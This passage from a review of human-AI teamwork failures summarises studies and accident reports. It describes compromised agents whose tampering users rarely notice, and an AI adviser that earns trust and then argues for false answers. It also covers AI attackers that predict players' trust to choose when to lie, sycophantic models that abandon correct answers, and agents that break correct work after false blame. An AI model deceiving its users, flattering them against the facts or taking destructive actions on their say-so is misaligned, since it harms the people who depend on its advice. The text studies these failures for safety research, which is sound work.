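If the person sees the input clearly and catches the machine's mistake, the team avoids that error, but the person may later reject the machine's good advice. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, tested whether the choice of tasks to attack affects how much trust people lose in the AI.

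The researchers asked 225 online workers to identify birds from nine categories with the help of a model that was 96% accurate. For each image, participants named the bird, saw the model's answer and then gave a final answer. The researchers altered five of the first 16 images so that the model got them wrong. They picked the five at random for some participants, and for others picked images that people were likely to feel sure about, using agreement among 179 earlier participants as a sign of confidence.

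The last ten images were the same for everyone; the researchers attacked none of them, and the model classified them all correctly. Participants who had seen the model fail on birds they probably knew agreed with it less often on these images than those who had seen it fail on random birds (p = 0.031). They also reported less trust in it, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). It made no detectable difference whether the model's wrong answers were random or as implausible as the researchers could make them.

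Since the model was right on all ten images, every final answer that disagreed with it was wrong, and the drop in agreement was also a drop in accuracy. In Fan and colleagues' simulation, lost trust protected the person from further attacks, but in this experiment it did harm because the attack had already stopped and the model was more accurate than the person.

However, the choice of images explained only about 2% of the variation in how often people agreed with the model. The contrast between the groups was also modest. Half of the first 16 images were of the kind people felt sure about, so a random choice of five would have included two or three of them on average.

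The rate at which participants switched to the model's answer after first choosing a different one is a more direct measure of reliance, and it showed no significant difference. Overall agreement also counts images where participants chose the model's answer from the start, so chance differences in first answers could explain part of the result. However, the switching rate is based on fewer images and may have missed a real effect.

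Every participant experienced an attack, so the experiment can show that one choice of images did more damage than another, but not how much either reduced reliance compared with no attack. A group that saw the model work normally throughout would have provided that comparison.

### When people notice nothing

The bird task made the model's mistakes unusually easy to detect because the evidence was a single picture in front of the participant. People who delegate a longer job to an AI agent may see only the finished product. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 303 people who worked with agents that the researchers had compromised. Without being told the study was about security, each person completed three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report or answering email.

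Afterwards, participants were asked a neutral question about whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual. Among those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". Across the whole study, 2.7% of participants correctly identified what had happened. Participants rated errors in the medical task as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks on it. More prominent warnings raised the overall share of participants who noticed an attack to between 20% and 25%.

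Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's concentration on the task. That is probably part of the explanation, but some of the attacks also gave people little to notice. In one task, the agent inflated the price of a travel option to steer the user towards a competitor. A person who sees only the agent's list of prices cannot tell that one is false without checking it elsewhere. The human-immunity argument therefore fails here at its first premise, even if the person is paying close attention.

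The researchers also describe an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals noticed fewer attacks than other users. With the general disclaimer, 6.8% of professionals and 9.6% of other users noticed an attack. Based on the group sizes given with these rates, that is about five of 69 and 11 of 114, a difference that could easily be chance. The results give no sign that expertise helped, but they are only weak evidence that it hurt. The paper also gives two different sets of sizes for its warning groups, so the exact rates are less reliable. As in the bird experiment, no group had an agent that worked properly, so we can't tell how many people would have reported something odd when nothing was wrong.

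People who do notice repeated errors may not be able to tell an attack from a malfunction. The first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* provides evidence on this. The researchers instructed the language model GPT-4.5 to argue for assigned answers, some of them false. The 123 participating students learned the right answer after each conversation.

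Students whose adviser had been wrong in the first four conversations knew it was unreliable, rating how often it said incorrect things at 5.6 on a seven-point scale. But when the researchers asked about the cause, students rated honest error (5.7) almost as highly as instructions to mislead (5.9). The distinction matters because if a machine is weak at some kinds of question, people can learn which ones and still use it for the rest. If someone is choosing when it lies, its past answers are a much weaker guide to whether the next one will be right.

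### An adviser that turns against its team

A compromised machine may also behave well until people trust it. In the same experiment, some students had an adviser that was right in each of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued against the student's answer to a question they had felt unsure about. When the adviser's position was false, it still persuaded 23 of 24 students (96%), compared with 71% for an adviser that had been right only half the time.

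People who are unsure may change their minds anyway, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The adviser's influence was still large, and it was no weaker when the advice was false. Across all conditions, advisers succeeded 82% of the time with false answers and 76% with true ones, a difference that was not significant. The third premise of the human-immunity argument therefore looks doubtful, at least on questions where people lack confidence.

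Musaffar and colleagues studied a longer betrayal in 25 teams of three university students, who played a quiz of 25 rounds. In each round, the players chose a difficulty level, answered a question alone, saw an AI assistant's answer and then discussed the question. Each player divided influence points among the three players and the AI. The team scored the points given to whoever was right. For example, if a player gave 50% of their points to themselves, 30% to the AI and 20% to a teammate, and only the AI was wrong, 70% of that player's points would count. The team then saw the correct answer.

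In the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time and did not attack. In each of the remaining 15, it predicted how its teammates would react and used this to decide whether to give a right or a wrong answer. The players did not know this. Twelve teams faced an attacker that made its predictions with the Beta trust model, adapted for groups. The other 13 faced one that used a neural network fitted to players' earlier behaviour.

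Both groups of teams scored lower in the attacked rounds than in the first ten. The drop was statistically significant for the neural-network attacker (p < 0.01) but not for the simpler one (p = 0.12). The neural-network attacker did significantly more damage than the simpler one (p < 0.05). An attacker with better predictions seems to be more harmful, but the groups had only 12 and 13 teams, so a few unusual teams could have had a large influence.

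No team played all 25 rounds with an honest AI, which weakens the comparison between earlier and later rounds. Players may have become tired or chosen harder questions as the game went on, and either could have lowered their scores without an attack. This is less of a problem when comparing the two attackers, because both groups had played equally long when the attacks began.

It is also unclear whether the teams suffered a mutual failure. The AI gave a wrong answer only when at least one player had got the question wrong. Some of the drop may therefore reflect the loss of a helpful teammate, and the players might have scored no better by themselves. To find out, the researchers would have needed teams that played without an AI.

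Teams learned to distrust the attacker. They gave fewer points to the AI's chosen answer over the rounds, most clearly in the neural-network condition (p < 0.001). Musaffar and colleagues write in one place that teams learned this quickly and in another that they learned it too late to prevent significant harm. Both may be true, because an attacker can do much of its damage in the first few rounds, when trust is still high. These players also found out the right answer after every question, helpful feedback that clinicians often lack.

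Players got better at judging the AI but not at judging each other. They did not give steadily more weight to their best player or less to their worst. The researchers suggest that people may be slow to reappraise other people, or that the players were too similar in ability to tell apart. They also suggest that the AI may have weakened the best player's standing by agreeing with that player when they were wrong. If so, the attack damaged trust between the players as well as trust in the AI, but the trends were too weak to show it.

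Musaffar and colleagues describe the simpler trust model more favourably in a 2026 version of the paper for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They write that it "does not lag too far behind" the neural network in predicting how players rate their teammates. They also say that both attackers can harm a team, a stronger claim than the 2025 result for the simpler attacker supports.

### Language models in place of the players

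Musaffar and colleagues also tested whether language models would divide the points better than the human teams had. They replayed the recorded games to several models, showing them each member's answers and record of successes, along with the team's chat. They left out the quiz questions because the models might have seen them in training. Over the whole game, DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than the human teams, and GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini scored slightly lower.

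Every model did significantly worse in the attacked rounds. Scores fell most for the two models designed to reason step by step, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, but these had also scored highest before the attack. The researchers speculate that a small early error grows as the model reasons from it. A simpler explanation is that a model that makes good use of reliable information can lose more when that information becomes unreliable.

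Access to the players' chat noticeably improved GPT-4o-mini, the only model the researchers tested with it. The chat evidently contained clues about who was right that were missing from the players' records, perhaps in how confidently players argued for their answers. The models were replaying games in which the attacker had responded to human players, so the comparison doesn't show how the models would fare against an attacker that adapted to them. Newer models have also replaced all four, so the exact scores are a weak guide to current systems.

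### Explanations that defend a wrong answer

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied what happens when an AI gives a wrong answer with a convincing explanation. Each of their 205 participants worked through 40 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. Each question came with an answer and a short explanation written by a language model. The answer was correct for ten questions and wrong for 30, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

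Participants also gave the main basis for their rating. In about 65% of cases, it was the explanation. For these ratings, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When participants relied on their own knowledge, in roughly a fifth of cases, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The nearly equal scores leave out the cases where people were most likely to catch an error, since someone who knows the answer doesn't need to rely on the explanation. Across all cases, trust was about 0.37 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a significant difference. Participants as a whole could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, though not very well.

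How well they could tell depended strongly on the question.

| Type of question | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |

Participants also trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones on hard questions. Fan and colleagues suggest that people defer to an explanation when they lack the confidence or knowledge to check it. A statement about medicine may sound authoritative even when it is false, while readers can sometimes find the gap in a logical argument. Participants also tended to keep more trust in explanations written like neutral expert advice than in flattering or emotional ones, so people can't rely on an obviously manipulative tone as a warning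 sign.

Participants' trust in the AI fell only slightly over the session, from an average rating of about 4.9 near the beginning to about 4.5 near the end, although three-quarters of its answers were wrong. Their trust in each answer depended mainly on that answer and its explanation, and whether the previous answer had been right had almost no effect. The heart-sound participants, who also received no feedback, were similarly slow to lose trust.

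Participants rated how much they trusted the answers but did not make a final decision. A rating of 4.5 is only just above the middle of the scale, and some people who gave it might have rejected the answer if something had depended on it. Every answer also came with an explanation, and no group saw the same wrong answers without one, so the experiment can't show how much of the trust came from the explanations. The participants were students and online workers, and a doctor might spot a false medical explanation that convinced most of them.

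### Believing a corrupted machine and rejecting a sound one

An attack can lead people to keep believing a corrupted machine, as most of Li and colleagues' participants seem to have done, or to reject a sound one after the attack ends, as in the bird experiment. Rejecting a sound machine can do more harm, because it may continue long after the attack.

In the first example of the team-accuracy formula, a person with 80% unaided accuracy followed a machine with 95% accuracy in 80% of cases, and the team was right in 92%. Suppose an attacker then makes the machine wrong in five cases. If the person follows it as often as before, the team's chance of being right in each of those cases falls from 92% to 16%, so the team gets 3.8 fewer answers right on average across the five.

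Now suppose the person finds out about the attack and afterwards follows the machine in only 40% of cases, although it is working normally again. The team's accuracy falls from 92% to 86%, and after 64 cases the team has lost more correct answers from the reduced reliance than from the attack. The halving of reliance is an assumption for illustration, and the bird experiment gives no reason to expect so large a drop.

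As long as the machine is more accurate than the person, rejecting its advice can at worst reduce the team's accuracy to what the person achieves alone, which is 80% in this example. Trusting a corrupted machine can reduce accuracy to zero if the person always follows its advice and the advice is always wrong. This is a reason to lean towards suspicion when an attack is plausible, provided that the person can do the job alone.

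Many people who work with machines have no alternative when the machine fails or they stop trusting it. The drone crews had no other pilot to turn to when theirs was hijacked, and an analyst who rejects a surveillance system's output may have no practical way to examine the raw data. In such teams, an attacker can do as much damage by destroying trust in a sound machine as by corrupting it.

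## Evidence on human errors that degrade the machine

The faults and attacks described so far started in the machine, but people can also pass their mistakes to it through labels, instructions, corrections and background information. For example, a clinician who misses a heart murmur might record "normal" in data that engineers later use for training, or tell a chatbot that the heart sounds fine before asking what is wrong with the patient. The error in these cases starts with the human, so the baseline for comparison is how well the machine does alone.

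### Biased labels

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traced how a small human bias passed into a model and then to new people. Fifty participants saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" slightly more than half the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. Fifty new people then judged sets of faces. After each judgment, they saw the network's answer and could change their own.

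In a second version, people replaced the network. They saw the first group's answers, judged some sets themselves, and passed their judgements on to another 50 participants. The table gives the share of "more sad" answers at each stage. An unbiased judge would give that answer 50% of the time.

| Stage | Network in the middle | People in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Network or people who learned from the first group | 65.3% | 54.8% |
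| New users before contact | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New users during contact, on average | 56.3% | 51.5% |

People working with the network became more biased, giving "more sad" answers 50.7% of the time in the first of six blocks and 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's judgement of the same set, so they had learned its tendency and weren't just copying it. In the all-human version, the last group's answers did not differ significantly from its baseline.

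The all-human chain had less bias to pass on, which alone could explain the difference. To check, the researchers told some participants that the network was a person and others that human answers came from an AI. In the last block, the first group answered "more sad" 55.3% of the time and the second 54.6%. Both figures are well below 61.4%, so the network's stronger bias and people's belief that they were dealing with an AI both seem to have contributed.

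The network probably amplified the bias because the human answers were so inconsistent. If people call a nearly balanced set "more sad" 53 times in 100, a network trained to match as many of their answers as possible does best by always labeling it "more sad". Glickman and Sharot tested this with artificial labels. A network trained on labels that were accurate apart from a 3-point bias also had a 3-point bias, while one trained on random labels with the same bias labeled every set "more sad".

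Training on people's answers also made the network less accurate. It judged 96% of new sets correctly when trained on correct labels, but only 66% when trained on people's answers. That is still slightly better than the people, who were correct 63% of the time. A model can therefore be more biased than the people who trained it and also a little more accurate, so a team that looked only at accuracy would miss the bias.

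Glickman and Sharot ran the chain once and did not retrain the network on the new users' answers, so they showed how a loop could form but did not observe one growing. They also did not test how long the learned bias lasts. It may fade, since people in the first group who worked alone lost most of their initial bias after the first block. Accuracy can spread in the same way as bias. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, and their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points when they worked with an accurate algorithm.

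### Models that give way to mistaken users

A person can also mislead a machine during a conversation, without retraining it. Language models tend to agree with what users say they believe, even when it is false, which researchers call sycophancy. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how long models go without agreeing to a false belief. Another language model played a user who never gave up the belief and argued with the model under test for up to 25 turns. The table shows how often four commercial models ended up stating the false belief as fact, over 100 questions.

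| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These figures include two to eight questions per model on which the model's first answer already lacked the correct position. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave way at turn 12. Its written reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to correct the user, but its reply contained no correction. Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning, the correct position still appeared there in 50% to 89% of the analysed turns in which the model gave way, so ignorance explains only some of the failures.

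The five-turn figures are probably closer to ordinary use, because few real users would repeat a mistake 24 times to a machine that keeps correcting them. In a shorter test, however, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) asked three recent models an older set of sycophancy questions and found rates at or near zero, which it attributes to the test having become too easy.

In medicine, a model's response to a human error depends on who makes it. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the facts of 1,035 cases, asked for a diagnosis, and then told them that either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours favoured a specific wrong diagnosis. Every model was less accurate after the clinicians' opinion than after the neighbours', by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. On the 600 cases from medical exams, the models averaged 52% after the neighbours' opinion and 30% after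 the clinicians'. The four models built for medicine were the most affected. Some of the gap came from other differences in the wording of the messages. When the researchers changed only the description of the source, GPT-5-mini's gap was 7 points, about half its original size.

A model can reasonably give a clinician's view more weight than a neighbour's, because clinicians are right more often. The test used by Tang and colleagues cannot show the benefit of this, since its users are always wrong and a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested both good and bad input on 61 published hospital cases with 21 versions of eight models. They showed each model a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and told it to do its own analysis. When the clinician's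 list contained the correct diagnosis, the model's list was 20.4 percentage points more likely to contain it than when the model worked alone. When the clinician's list omitted it, the model's list was 5.4 points less likely to contain it.

On these averages, sharing a list improves the model's answers as long as the clinician's list is right in more than about one case in five. The team benefits less than this suggests, because a model that copies a correct diagnosis from the clinician's list gives the clinician no new information. Sharing the list makes the model's answers worse when the clinician has missed the diagnosis, which is when the clinician needs the model most. The copied material also looks like an independent second opinion.

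Misleading input lowered GPT-4o's score by 29.8 points but barely lowered Gemini 3 Pro's. The misleading clinicians also proposed harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of those that expert raters judged potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. The average across all models was 32%, but it fell to 5% when counting only suggestions that a model repeated in more than half of 20 runs, so much of the repetition was occasional.

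An agent that can change files and settings may destroy correct work because of a person's mistake. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, let agents reach a correct result in 365 tasks and then falsely blamed that result for a later problem. In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a fault. The agent finds no replacement and predicts that removing the certificate's link to the site will disable secure connections, but removes the link anyway and takes the service down. Of the 14 models tested, the worst damaged correct work in 60% of runs. Stronger models often damaged the work after finding the evidence that supported it.

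This closely fits the definition of mutual failure, because the agent would have done better if the person had said nothing. But the researchers designed the tasks so that the agent could not check the accusation, and no person had to approve its actions. The accuser was always wrong, as in the test by Tang and colleagues, so the benchmark rewards an agent that ignores complaints. The safe response in these tasks was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence, which would also be sensible if the complaint might be true.

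### What the person does next

If a machine repeats a person's mistake back to them, the person may take it as confirmation and become more certain. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly. Their argument uses Bayes' rule, which says how much an example d should change belief in a hypothesis h:

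p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) · p(h).

The belief in a hypothesis after seeing the example is proportional to the belief before seeing it times the probability of the example if the hypothesis were true.

Suppose someone is trying to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The correct rule is "any even numbers", but they think "even numbers that go up by two" is equally likely. Ten possible sequences fit the narrow rule and 1,000 fit the broad one. The person mentions the narrow rule, and a chatbot offers 8-10-12. That sequence had a 1 in 10 chance under the narrow rule and a 1 in 1,000 chance under the broad one, so the person's odds in favour of the narrow rule rise to 100 to 1.

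The chatbot's example was true and the person's arithmetic was right, but the person wrongly assumed that the chatbot had drawn the example at random from everything the real rule allows. The chatbot had picked it to match the person's guess. A random sequence of even numbers would have contradicted the guess 99 times in 100.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who saw three sequences and gave a guess and a confidence rating each time. The share who found the rule was 5.9% among people who worked with default GPT-5.1 and 29.5% among those who saw random even numbers. Confidence on a 100-point scale rose by 5.4 points with GPT-5.1 and fell by 56.8 with random numbers. Most people in both groups were still wrong at the end, but those who had seen random numbers were much more aware of it. The task was abstract and had only three rounds, and wrong answers had no consequences.

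Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had 24 students repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and the other with one that corrected them. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, the latter not significantly different from zero. Seventeen of the 24 did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and some blamed their own questions for its poor advice. The students never worked without a chatbot, so the experiment does not show whether the agreeable one was worse than no help.

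A machine that disagrees with people can change what they decide. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis, when the AI contradicted people's diagnoses, they kept their own in 176 trials and switched to the AI's suggestion in 148. Those who kept their diagnosis became less confident in it. An agreeable machine removes this chance of correction, though people can also switch to a wrong suggestion, as automation bias would predict.

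The largest test of final decisions found less harm than these experiments might suggest. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, including investing, forecasting and sharing money. Participants stated their initial leaning, then made a final choice with or without first chatting with an AI. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet the gap between the final choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller with the AI than without it. In tasks with a correct answer, the AI improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

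Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had wrongly predicted that the AI would push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think participants expected some flattery, discounted it, and still learned useful facts and counterarguments. Making the AI more sycophantic reduced the benefit, but choices still did not move significantly further apart than without AI.

The two findings are compatible because the chatbots passed on different information. In the number task, a person with the wrong rule needed to see a counterexample, and GPT-5.1 seldom supplied one. In the decision tasks, the AI favoured one side but still mentioned the other. But participants had one chat per decision, and their first leaning was often a preference rather than a factual error. The decision experiment is therefore good evidence that sycophancy does not usually make decisions more extreme, but weaker evidence about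 someone who keeps discussing the same false belief with a chatbot for weeks.

### When people run out of attention

Machines also rely on people to check doubtful cases and correct mistakes. *DDoD* (Tag, van Berkel and colleagues, 2022) describes how an attacker might exhaust those people's attention. The idea extends the "sponge attack", in which an input makes a model use as much time or energy as possible. In one earlier demonstration, such inputs increased a commercial translation system's response time from one millisecond to six seconds. In a "dual denial of decision" attack, the input also makes the model unsure of its answer, so that it hands the case to a person and uses up human attention as well as computing resources.

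The attack can work without making the model give a wrong answer, unlike an adversarial perturbation. Tag and colleagues imagine an attacker who buys advertising space behind automatic passport gates and displays images that confuse the cameras. Suppose the gates process 10,000 travellers a day and refer 3% of them to officers, who can check 400 people carefully. If the images made the gates unsure about another 3% of travellers, the officers would have 600 people to check. They could let queues build up or check each person less carefully, even though the gates had not misidentified anyone.

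Tag and colleagues propose dual denial of decision but report no experiment. Their questions for future research include how vulnerable teams are and how an overloaded person's decisions would affect the model. Evidence that people miss more when they are tired or busy makes the human half of the attack plausible, but nobody has shown that one set of inputs can impair both the person and the model in a working team.

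*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines overload without an attacker, following 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company asked them to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

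| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer's load doubled, but a typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers' careful attention seems to have had a fixed limit, as the attack concept assumes. Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and if anything fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code.

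This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reversals are a coarse measure. Somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the change that caused it, and fewer people were reading the code. The measure also misses failures in service and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6 and new features by a factor of 2.1, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending, so other companies might cope less well.

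Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on how much people check AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and that the rate for those written with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very productive accounts caused it.

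### When a loop grows

An error that passes once from a person to a machine does limited damage. If the machine's output then changes what people give it next, the error can come back, and whether it grows depends on how much comes back. Let b be the size of the human bias, m the factor by which the machine multiplies it, and s the share of the machine's bias that people take on. After one full pass, the human bias is

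b′ = g·b, with g = m·s.

The error grows from pass to pass only if g is greater than 1, meaning that each pass returns more error than it received. A single error shrinks with every pass if g is less than 1, which can happen even when the machine amplifies the error. For example, if a machine makes a bias five times larger but people take on less than a fifth of the result, the bias still shrinks.

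The face experiment allows a rough estimate of g. The network turned a human bias of 3.1 percentage points into 15.3, so m was about 5. New users took on 6.4 points on average, so s was about 0.42 and g about 2.1. With people in place of the network, the same calculation gives a g of about 0.3. The network did not amplify the bias when it was trained on accurate labels, so m would be 1. If people took on the same share as before, g would be 0.42 and the bias would shrink. Consistent labels could thus determine whether the bias grows or dies out.

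The value of 2.1 applies to a single pass. The bias could not keep doubling for more than a few passes, because it cannot exceed 50 points, at which every answer is "more sad". People might also notice if the network answered "more sad" far too often. To measure how the bias changes over several passes, researchers would have to retrain the network on the new group's answers after each pass.

Even a loop with g below 1 can do harm if people keep making new mistakes. If they add an error of size e on every pass, the total settles at e/(1 − g). With g = 0.5, the total is twice the error they would make without the loop. If their skill declined after long use of AI, e would rise.

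Nobody has measured g in conversations. Tang and colleagues recorded how a persistent user wears down a model, and Batista and Griffiths recorded how an agreeable model makes people more certain, but neither study tracked both changes in the same conversation. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a single chat brought people with opposite leanings closer together, whereas a growing loop would push them further apart.

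In the heart clinic, whether clinicians' errors degrade the model depends mainly on where its training labels come from. If engineers take the labels from ultrasound scans rather than clinicians' records, a missed murmur cannot become a wrong label in retraining, although a clinician can still give the model wrong information about the current patient.

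## Accident investigations and field studies

Accident investigators reconstruct events from wreckage, flight recorders, sensor logs and company records. They can often establish what each teammate did, and when, to within a second, in danger that no laboratory could impose. But they usually have only one case, chosen because it ended badly, whereas experimenters can choose the fault and repeat it.

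Air France flight 447, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Uber test car collision in Tempe, Arizona, are among the best-documented accidents involving automation. In each, a human failure led to a machine failure, or the reverse, more than once.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was crossing the Atlantic at night, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. About eight minutes after the captain left the cockpit to rest, leaving two copilots in charge, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. The table follows the reconstruction in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigators.

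| Time since the autopilot switched off | What failed | What it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The machine lost its speed readings, and the autopilot switched itself off | The copilots had to fly by hand, and no message told them why |
| First 10 seconds or so | The flying pilot raised the nose to 11 degrees | The aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound continuously, and the flying pilot kept the nose up | The wings stalled, meaning that they lost much of their lift |
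| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The computers rejected their own readings, and the stall warning stopped | The captain, who had just returned, found two confused copilots and contradictory signals |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The crew never identified the stall | The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board |

The A330's computers normally prevent a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall. When they detected that the airspeed readings conflicted, they switched to a mode without this protection. The messages on the crew's screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but not the conflict itself. The flight director, a pair of bars that show a pilot which way to steer, disappeared and came back several times, and sometimes indicated a nose-up input. An alert tone sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning.

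The left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61. The other copilot prolonged the right-hand fault by switching the flying pilot's display to a source that was still giving false speeds. All the displays agreed again about 15 seconds after the stall warning began, but the failure that the false speeds had caused in the crew continued.

The crew's failure then impaired the stall warning. Airbus had designed the computers to disregard the angle of the air meeting the wings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, far below normal flying speed. The stall warning depended on that angle, so it stopped when the stall became severe. When the flying pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, the pilot seems to have reacted by pulling the nose up, which silenced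 the warning.

BEA also simulated the aircraft's first minute without the flying pilot's inputs. In the simulation, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its height and pitch changed little. The crew's inputs therefore made things worse at first, although the simulation is too short to show that the aircraft could have kept flying without them.

The Air France crew shared weaknesses with other crews who faced the same fault and landed safely. The investigators studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot switched off every time, but every aircraft stayed within its flight limits, so the fault did not make a crash inevitable. The investigators found no sign that any of these crews had applied the procedure for unreliable speeds, and four crews did not identify the problem. Many crews who heard a stall warning in such events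 thought it was inconsistent with the situation.

Thirteen cases are too few to show how often such a fault leads to disaster. Even if one in ten of these faults ended in a crash, 13 cases in a row would pass without a crash about a quarter of the time. Also, the investigators could study only events with enough recorded information.

The accident largely fits Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves operators out of practice when they must take over. But the copilots may never have learned some of the skills they needed. They had almost 9,500 flying hours between them, yet they had received no training in flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude. Their simulator exercises on stalls took place at low altitude, and they expected the stall warning.

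French courts have disagreed about who was responsible for the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. In 2023, a court cleared Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter, finding "no indisputable link of causality" between their errors and the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026, an appeal court convicted both companies and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Both companies say they will appeal (Newsday, 2026). The investigators, whose job excludes assigning blame, listed the pilots' inputs among the causes, along with weaknesses in training, cockpit displays and the reporting of earlier incidents. The recorded sequence includes failures by both human and machine, although the appeal court held only the companies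 responsible.

### Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose when it calculated that the aircraft might stall. It relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's notice *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. The first failures were human. A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated an angle-of-attack sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), and Lion Air's maintenance staff did not catch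 the error. The sensor then indicated that the aircraft's nose was much too high.

KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) how the crew of the previous flight met the same fault. They switched off the motor that MCAS used to move the tail surface, regained control and flew on to Jakarta. But they left important symptoms out of their written report, so the maintenance staff and the next crew did not learn how serious the fault was.

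The next morning, the sensor's false reading set off warnings about a stall and about conflicting speed and altitude readings, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft dived into the sea. Neither the flight manual nor the crew's training mentioned MCAS, according to The Phnom Penh Post.

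One wrong sensor thus made the machine act dangerously and also produced alerts that took up the attention the crew needed to work out why. AVweb's *Lion Air* summarises the Indonesian finding that Boeing had made incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond. A designer who tests how quickly pilots react to an unexpected nose-down movement, with nothing else wrong, will overestimate how well they cope when several warnings arrive together.

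The two Lion Air flights come unusually close to the comparison that defines a mutual failure. The aircraft and the faulty sensor were the same, but the crew that switched off the failing software, MCAS, did better than the crew that left it on. The comparison covers only two crews, however, and the one that switched MCAS off took several minutes to find that solution.

The sensor was only part of the cause. Bellamy (2019) notes that the Indonesian investigators listed 89 findings and no single cause. Mistakes in repair, maintenance, reporting, design and certification each removed a chance to stop the failure before it reached the crew.

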